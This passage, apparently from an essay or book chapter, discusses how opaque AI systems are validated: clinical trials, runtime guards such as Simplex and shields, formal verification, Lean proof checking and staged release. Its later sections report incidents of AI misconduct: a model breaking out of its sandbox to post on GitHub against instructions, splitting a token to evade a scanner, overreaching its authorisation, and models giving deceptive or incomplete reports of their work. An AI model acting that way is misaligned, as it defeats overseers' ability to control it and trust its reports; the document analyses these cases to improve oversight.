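People can also cause a shift deliberately. A fraudster who discovers a kind of application that a lender's network wrongly approves will submit it repeatedly, so an error that might have occurred once in a million honest applications is no longer rare.

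An accurate understanding of how a system works lets people predict its behaviour in cases they haven't tested. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will bear a load it has never carried. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a large neural network, so its good results are weaker evidence about new cases the more those cases differ from the tested ones.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is one of the best examples of validation by results. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women attending breast screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in much of Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for them to see.

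The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
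| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if they ruled out a rise of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore met the standard, although the trial doesn't prove that it reduces interval cancers. AI support also cut the number of radiologist readings by 44%.

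This is strong evidence because the trial tested the decision hospitals have to make, compared AI with current practice and followed the women afterwards. An accuracy test on old mammograms would not have shown the difference in interval cancers. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the control group's next screening will find. Others may be tumours that would never have caused harm, and treating them would be the kind of overtreatment that worries Véliz and colleagues. Only longer follow-up can separate the two, and the trial didn't measure whether AI saves lives.

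The MASAI trial used one AI system in one country, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It therefore doesn't show that the software can safely dismiss low-risk mammograms on its own.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic, which sells electronic health records, built a model to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUC values between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but few outsiders had checked the model's performance.

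In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

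Comparing Epic's sepsis model with doctors gave a worse result. Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whose doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time. Those were the patients it could have helped most. Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert level would change the number of alerts but not the AUC, which is calculated across all possible levels.

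In the 2026 essay *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt says Epic's sepsis model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. He blames the model's black-box nature for hiding this circular reasoning. But the model was a form of logistic regression, and it was opaque because Epic kept its details secret. If Epic had published the inputs and their weights, a doctor could have spotted the problem without a study of 38,455 hospital stays.

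Epic has since changed the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that a new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current version. Neither does a 2024 study from Michigan, which found that the original did about as well as guessing when counting only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Training on local data should reduce the effect of differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model that needs its own validation.

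The results eventually exposed the fault, but the independent test came after hospitals had put the model into use. The Swedish researchers, by contrast, ran their test as a trial with a control group and a standard set in advance.

### When results can stand in for explanation

Good results alone justify believing an opaque system's outputs when failures are common enough to count, outcomes become known, and the cases in use resemble those in the tests. Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions. A group of 100,000 women includes enough cancers for a useful comparison, most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, and a screening programme can check its interval cancers every year. Requiring an explanation of each risk score before using such a system would probably mean more work for radiologists and more missed cancers.

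Large trials matter less when someone can check each output. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* would allow a doctor to use a black box if she can independently confirm its diagnosis, just as a writer can recognize a mistake once a spelling checker points it out. Such checking protects the patient more against false alarms than against omissions, since a doctor can't confirm a diagnosis that the system hasn't suggested and she hasn't considered.

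Lending is a harder case because a lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can measure defaults among the people it approves, but to find out whether its refusals were justified, it would need to approve some applicants at random or use a readable model. A regulator shouldn't accept results alone as validation of a lending model.

Results can't replace explanation when one rare failure would be catastrophic, when the system will meet situations unlike any in its tests, or when opponents are searching for its weaknesses. A plant operator who has run 3,000 tests without a failure can't justify claiming a failure rate of one in a million. Post hoc explanations wouldn't justify that claim either, since they can suggest faults to test for but can't show that no others exist. Formal proof could rule out other faults if the component is simple enough. Otherwise the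 operator has to restrict what the system can do, so that even an unforeseen failure causes only limited harm.

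## Limiting an opaque system with a component that can be verified

If nobody can show that a neural network never fails dangerously, its operator can put a component called a guard between the network and whatever it controls. The guard checks each output and overrides any that could cause harm. Engineers don't need to know how the network chooses its outputs, because the case for safety depends on the guard, which they can keep simple enough to verify.

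### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle behind Simplex, the best-known design, in a 2001 article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". For example, a fast, complicated program for sorting a list might contain bugs, so the system checks that its output is in order and contains exactly the original items. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead. The final list is correct no matter how many bugs the fast program has. Foo, in a set of slides about the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reports Sha's conclusion that a simple, reliable core improves reliability more than building the same system in several different ways.

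A car's bad action can't be undone, so its guard has to check what an action will lead to before allowing it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and as recoverable if a verified fallback controller can keep the system in admissible states from then on. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is in an admissible state, since it hasn't crashed, but not in a recoverable one.

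Let *R* be the set of recoverable states. At each step, a monitor predicts the next state under the network's proposed action, and the system applies the rule

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{the network's} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } R \\ \text{the fallback's} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the prediction is uncertain, every state that might follow has to be in *R*. A system that starts in *R* then stays there, however the network works, because the network's action takes effect only when it leads to another state in *R*, and the fallback keeps the system in *R*.

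Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and the fallback is to brake as hard as possible. At speed *v* and with braking *b*, the car needs *v*²/2*b* to stop. If the network proposes an acceleration *a* for the next τ seconds, the speed and the gap *d* become

$$v' = v + a\tau, \qquad d' = d - v\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2$$

and the guard allows the action only if

$$d' \ge \frac{v'^2}{2b}$$

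Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), can brake at 5 m/s², and has a guard that runs every half second. At the network's proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before the guard runs again.

| Gap now | Gap after half a second | Distance then needed to stop | Guard's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 49.75 m | 44.1 m | Allow |
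| 52 m | 41.75 m | 44.1 m | Brake |

When the car is 52 metres from the obstacle, it needs 40 metres to stop, so braking at once leaves 12 metres to spare. If the guard let it accelerate and braked half a second later, the car would hit the obstacle at almost 5 metres per second.

A cruder rule, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes as common, is to shrink *R* by the furthest the state could move in one step and switch to the fallback whenever the state is outside the smaller set. This rule doesn't require a prediction for each proposed action, but it triggers the fallback more often because it allows for the worst possible action.

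When other vehicles are moving, a monitor has to account for everywhere they might go. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes one that calculates the set of positions the car could reach and switches to the safety controller if that set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set. The calculation has to finish early enough for the safety controller to act. Engineers can save time with an approximation, but any error has to make the sets too large, so the safety controller will take over in some situations that were safe.

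### Shields and aircraft systems

A guard can leave the network in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes Simplex, which hands control to the fallback, from shielding, which rejects or modifies individual actions. In the 52-metre case, a shield could reduce the acceleration to about 0.9 m/s², the most that would still allow the car to stop, instead of braking hard.

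Shields are particularly useful in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Without a shield, a robot might have to drive off a ledge to learn to avoid it. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed in 2018 how to construct a shield automatically from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct an unsafe choice before it is carried out. But if the learner never receives a penalty for the actions the shield corrects, it may keep proposing them and be dangerous if the shield is removed.

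Aircraft already use guards such as Auto GCAS, which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its only fallback is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Such designs, which monitor a system while it operates, are called runtime assurance. The main controller can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. The same survey describes one approach to certifying it that puts most of the burden of proof on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback, so that the main controller doesn't have to meet standards it can't meet.

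Even the fallback can be hard to verify in advance, since the best way to keep several aircraft apart may itself involve a neural network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead check each plan the fallback produces. If a new plan fails the check, the system continues with the last plan that passed. They prove that this method is safe and apply it to groups of F-16s with neural controllers that sometimes issue unsafe commands. The method still requires the checking program and its model of how the aircraft move to be correct.

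Making a system safe can greatly reduce its performance. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over, so one bad proposal can make the network useless for the rest of a mission. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add a way to return control to the network, and they retrain it on the situations in which it proposed something unsafe. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. An operator should report how often the fallback takes over, because a system whose network triggers it every few minutes may be safe but hardly worth deploying.

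### Proving properties of the network itself

Engineers can sometimes omit a guard by proving that the network never produces certain outputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original advice table took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a sharp left turn or no turn.

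In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a tool called Reluplex and used it to prove properties of these networks. They proved, for example, that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The proof covers all distances and speeds within a stated range, whereas testing could cover only some of them. It doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how they respond to a sequence of instructions.

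The difficulty comes from the network's units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a tiny network with two such units computes

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

and an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never above 1 when *x* is between 0 and 3. Bounding each unit separately isn't enough: the first lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, which allows *y* to be as high as 3. The engineer has to split the range. For *x* up to 1, the second unit is zero and *y* equals *x*. Above that, both units are active and *y* is exactly 1, so the property holds. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex succeeded by splitting only where it had to.

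Later tools calculate much tighter bounds and run on graphics processors. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for them, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But size is a poor measure of what the tools can prove, because a large network can be easy to verify if the range of inputs is tiny. The usual property for image classifiers is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given image changes the label:

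$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The proof applies only to images close to *x*, and the label may be wrong for all of them. For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead and approaching" is a range of distances and angles, but nobody can write a similar formula in pixels for "a pedestrian is in the road". Engineers therefore can't formally state the property they would most like to prove about a driving network.

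### Checking proofs written by opaque models

Mathematicians have an unusually good guard against a language model's errors. The model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from explicit logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks the steps. It doesn't matter how the model found the proof. If the proof fails the check, mathematicians can simply decline to accept the result.

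A program can check an opaque system's proof even when nobody can read it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

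OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 illustrates the risk of formally checking only some of an opaque system's results. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs". OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

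By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. For a smaller release in August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model had formalised every argument. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should also have put verified work first in October, by announcing those manuscripts before the others. That would have been a sensible use of the guard, because readers could have relied on those theorems while experts examined the rest.

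A successful check supports the theorem as written in Lean, but not necessarily the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it corrected the error without saying so, and the translation passed the check. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One bound stated in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean proof needs five. They argue that the Lean check can't show that OpenAI's paper is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong. OpenAI responded that its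 models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Lean can also verify a proof of the wrong theorem. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. After a committee released the Lean code, a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. If the objection is right, the kernel checked the proof correctly, but the theorem is weaker than OpenAI's claim. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the question, although that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

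The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. He then found that the same method could make Lean accept a false statement. The kernel had skipped a check on certain data types, and Lean's developers fixed the bug the day they received a report, as IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) describes. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Nobody has a comparable way to cross-check the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof.

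### Specifications, sensors and safe fallbacks

Outside mathematics, a guard also depends on measurements and assumptions about the physical world. If the car in the example can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A guard that still assumes 5 m/s² would start braking at 52 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof would still be valid, but only for a dry road. A distance sensor that reads ten metres too high is just as dangerous. Engineers can allow for known errors by widening the margins, but the guard will then intervene more often.

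The guard also has to keep working when the opaque system fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer and it freezes, the car loses both. The psychologist and AI researcher John Fox, whom MIRI quotes, made the broader point in 1993 that user errors, lost data and incompatible software can all undermine a formally verified system.

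Some systems have no fallback that is safe indefinitely. A car that stops in a motorway lane to avoid an obstacle may be struck from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. An artificial pancreas can prevent dangerously low blood sugar by suspending insulin, but a patient who goes without insulin for too long can become seriously ill. In such cases, engineers have to prove that the fallback is safe long enough for someone to take over.

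Social decisions are harder still, because people often can't write down what a correct decision is. Sometimes the law supplies the rule. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, mentions French researchers who used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A lender can also have a guard block any loan whose repayments exceed 40% of the borrower's income, or check that raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal. But a guard can't block every refusal of someone who would have repaid, because nobody knows at the time who would. A guard can therefore limit the lender's losses much more easily than it can protect applicants from mistaken refusals.

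A lender also has no neutral fallback when the guard flags an application as unlike those in the training data. Refusing it may be unfair, approving it may lead to a loan the borrower can't repay, and sending it to staff takes time. If the guard flags 5% of 100,000 applications and each takes half an hour to review, staff need 2,500 hours. Recent immigrants with short credit histories might make up most of those cases and wait weeks for an answer that other applicants get at once. In bail decisions, detention harms the defendant and release may endanger someone else, so a court can't treat either as equivalent to stopping the car.

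## Releasing an opaque system in stages

A court, a lender or a hospital often has no safe fallback like a car's brakes, but it can limit how many people an opaque system affects before its faults are found. In a staged release, the organisation starts with cases in which the system can't affect anyone and then widens its use step by step. To move to the next step, the organisation must pass a gate, a decision point that requires specified evidence.

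### From past data to routine use

Suppose a hospital wants a neural network to flag urgent chest X-rays. It first tests the network on stored X-rays whose diagnoses it already knows. It then runs the network in shadow mode, on live cases but without letting the outputs affect anybody. Next, a few doctors see the flags and check them in a pilot. If that goes well, the hospital extends the system to other sites, monitors it and keeps a way to withdraw it.

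| Stage | Evidence the gate needs | Who decides | What sends the system back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past data | Better results than current practice on outside data, including for subgroups | Hospital staff who didn't build the system | Poor results for any large group |
| Shadow mode | Similar results on live cases | Clinical governance committee | A marked drop in accuracy |
| Supervised pilot | Staff catch errors, and patients do at least as well as before | The committee, with an independent safety reviewer | A serious injury, or more errors than the agreed limit |
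| Wider use | Results hold at each new site | Hospital board, and a regulator where the law requires it | Worse results at one site |
| Monitoring | Regular results within the agreed limits | A named person who can switch the system off | Declining results, or an untested update |

The hospital should set the limits before it sees any results, because people who have spent a year on a system are likely to treat a narrow miss as a pass. The hospital also needs to be able to work without the system. For example, a breast-screening programme that employed fewer radiologists because of AI support couldn't quickly return to having two of them read every mammogram.

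### What shadow mode reveals

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on past data. When the team ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. The further sets matter because a team that repairs a model and retests it on the same patients may only have fitted it to those patients.

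Shadow mode is relatively easy to approve because it leaves patients' care unchanged. For an AI system that prioritised chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, local governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. The results then informed the system's settings and its safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to use. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, before doctors see any outputs the team must also check for bias across groups of patients and record how the system handles difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.

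There is no agreed standard for passing a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare and wide differences in how researchers report them. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor how many patients its silent trial included and who checked the outputs.

Shadow mode, like a test on stored records, can't show how doctors will respond to the outputs. It also works better for systems that make predictions than for systems that take actions. A system that carries out a long task on a computer needs the result of each action before it can choose the next, so in shadow mode its developer has to simulate those results.

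### How large a pilot has to be

Suppose a system has a hidden failure rate *p*, the cases are independent and staff notice a share *d* of the failures. The chance that they notice at least one failure in *n* cases is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

For a failure rate of 0.5%, this gives:

| Share of failures noticed | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63% | 99.3% |
| Half | 39% | 92% |
| One in ten | 10% | 39% |

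A pilot of 200 cases with no reported failures is therefore weak evidence, even if staff notice every failure. For a 95% chance of noticing at least one, the hospital needs about 600 cases if staff notice every failure and about 1,200 if they notice half. Doctors who check only the flagged X-rays will notice false alarms but few missed diagnoses. If a second doctor rereads one in ten of the unflagged X-rays, the bottom row applies to missed diagnoses.

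Pilots also cause harm. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the hospital should expect one failure in 200 cases, five in 1,000, and about 500 if it releases the system to 100,000 patients at once. A doctor who notices a failure in time may prevent the injury. If the hospital runs the pilot until staff notice a failure, the expected number of failures by then is 1/*d*, where *d* is the share of failures they notice, whatever the failure rate. That is one if they notice every failure and ten if they notice one in ten. Better checking can therefore protect more patients than a smaller pilot.

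A single failure shouldn't always end a pilot. If doctors alone fail in 1% of cases, a system that fails in 0.5% is an improvement, and stopping it would harm patients. The hospital should stop the pilot immediately after any of the most serious failures, and compare the rate of other failures with current practice.

The same arithmetic limits how fast a release should expand. After *n* cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/*n*, so the next *m* cases could bring about 3*m*/*n* failures. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the next 10,000 could bring about 30 failures and the next 1,000 about three, which may still be too many if each failure could kill someone.

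The hospital also has to wait for outcomes before it expands the release. A lender that approves 1,000 loans in a month and sees no defaults, for example, has learned almost nothing about how many borrowers will default, since they rarely do so that soon.

### Early use in clinics

In 2022, an international group of researchers published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for small early studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. These studies come between tests on stored data and large trials. Researchers who follow the guideline report errors, harm to patients, how the actual users differed from the intended ones, and how often users followed the system's advice.

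Google's eye-disease system shows why this stage is useful. The system had been highly accurate on stored retinal photographs, but when nurses in 11 Thai clinics began using it, it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images for poor quality, often because the rooms weren't dark enough. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey. Accuracy measured only on accepted images would not have revealed this problem.

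Once doctors act on a system's outputs, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose a sepsis model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. In shadow mode, 30% of its alerts prove correct. In use, the alerts prompt treatment that prevents half of those cases, so only 15% appear correct. A monitor who looked only at this figure might mistake the prevented cases for false alarms and withdraw the model. If the developer retrains the model on the new records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk, which is how the pneumonia model learned its asthma rule.

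The hospital can avoid this by withholding alerts from a random group of patients, but that becomes hard to justify once the alerts appear to save lives. It can instead keep the results from shadow mode as a baseline and compare how many patients develop sepsis before and after the launch. This is less reliable because the two periods may differ for other reasons.

### Changes agreed in advance

An update can make earlier evidence obsolete, but a full review of every update would discourage developers from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan, and it finalised guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the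 manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Any change outside the plan may need one.

The gate then applies to the procedure for making changes as well as to the device. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a model every year and release the new version only if its detection rate on a protected test set is no more than one percentage point below an earlier version's. If the plan compares each version with the previous one, five updates could lower the detection rate by five points without breaking the rule. A good plan would compare every update with the version the FDA originally reviewed.

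### Permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides when companies may carry paying passengers. In 2025, the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 miles of testing at each step for ordinary cars. That distance can expose common faults, but 50,000 miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate is below about 60 per million miles, which is almost 80 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculations.

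The step with a safety driver also carries risks. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Herzberg hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and a car company can't ask every pedestrian for consent the way a hospital can usually ask its patients.

A rare accident led to the best-known withdrawal of a permit. In August 2023, the Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe fallback, but here it made her injuries worse. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and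 accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a report omitting the dragging. A regulator that relies on a company's own account of an accident can't properly judge whether a system should move to the next stage, so permits should give the regulator direct access to recordings.

Waymo, now the largest American operator, has much better evidence. A study compared 56.7 million of its driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with the records of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company ran the study itself, and the figure for serious injuries is based on only a handful of crashes. Testing the death rate would take 275 million miles even if nobody died, about five times the distance studied. Still, the gap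 is large enough that keeping such cars off the road until someone can explain their networks would probably lead to more injuries.

A low overall crash rate can hide a particular fault, however. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo issued an update meant to fix the problem. A regulator should therefore require a low overall crash rate and also tests for each known fault after an update.

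### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

AI laboratories can also stage a release by function, giving everyone a model but only some users its most dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which requires OpenAI's strongest safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

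OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers full access to Astra, then extend it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Other users would get a version that refuses such work. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with disallowed cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including classifiers that look for misuse, so the real chance should be lower.

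*Path to Astra* doesn't state what the testers have to find, or not find, before access widens, so outsiders can't tell what would stop the expansion. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a reason to widen access quickly.

Keeping access narrow also has drawbacks. In November, OpenAI offered a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cyber agency used the company's models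 to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are now available for all four. Whoever decides whether to widen access should consider both the flaws that defenders would miss during a delay and the attacks that the delay would prevent.

### A pilot that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of a system that returned to an earlier stage of release. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. The model had passed the existing tests, but it behaved in ways those tests hadn't covered.

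In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to stop it reaching the outside world, and posted its results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

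OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

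The limited pilot served its purpose, but the evidence for reopening it is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say what share of bad actions the monitor caught, and it acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. Whoever decides whether to widen a release should judge failures by the harm they could have caused.

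Withdrawal also cannot undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in several record-setting entries. The consequences would have been much worse if the model had posted patients' records.

The model caused these problems in a pilot, but a capable system can do harm earlier, during testing. In a July 2026 test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each one before restoring it, at "great cost" to its research. Staged release assumes that testing is safe, so developers of systems that can act need a check before testing begins. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes one such check, an alignment evaluation that can block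 even internal use of Astra.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reports its work to the user. OpenAI cancelled the release just before its annual developer conference, so its safety checks could stop a release despite at least some commercial pressure.

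The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that its rival Anthropic was days from going public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

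One of Jain's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 may well be better at this than GPT-6.1 and still worse than GPT-6. But the comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved enough to meet OpenAI's standard or the standard changed. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a numerical limit before each round of tests and reporting all three models' results against it. Ideally, someone outside the company with no stake in the launch date would decide whether the model had met the limit.

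### Better results or better explanations

For most systems, moving to the next stage should depend mainly on better results, as in the MASAI trial. Requiring a better explanation at every stage would tend to favour explanations that please reviewers over accurate ones.

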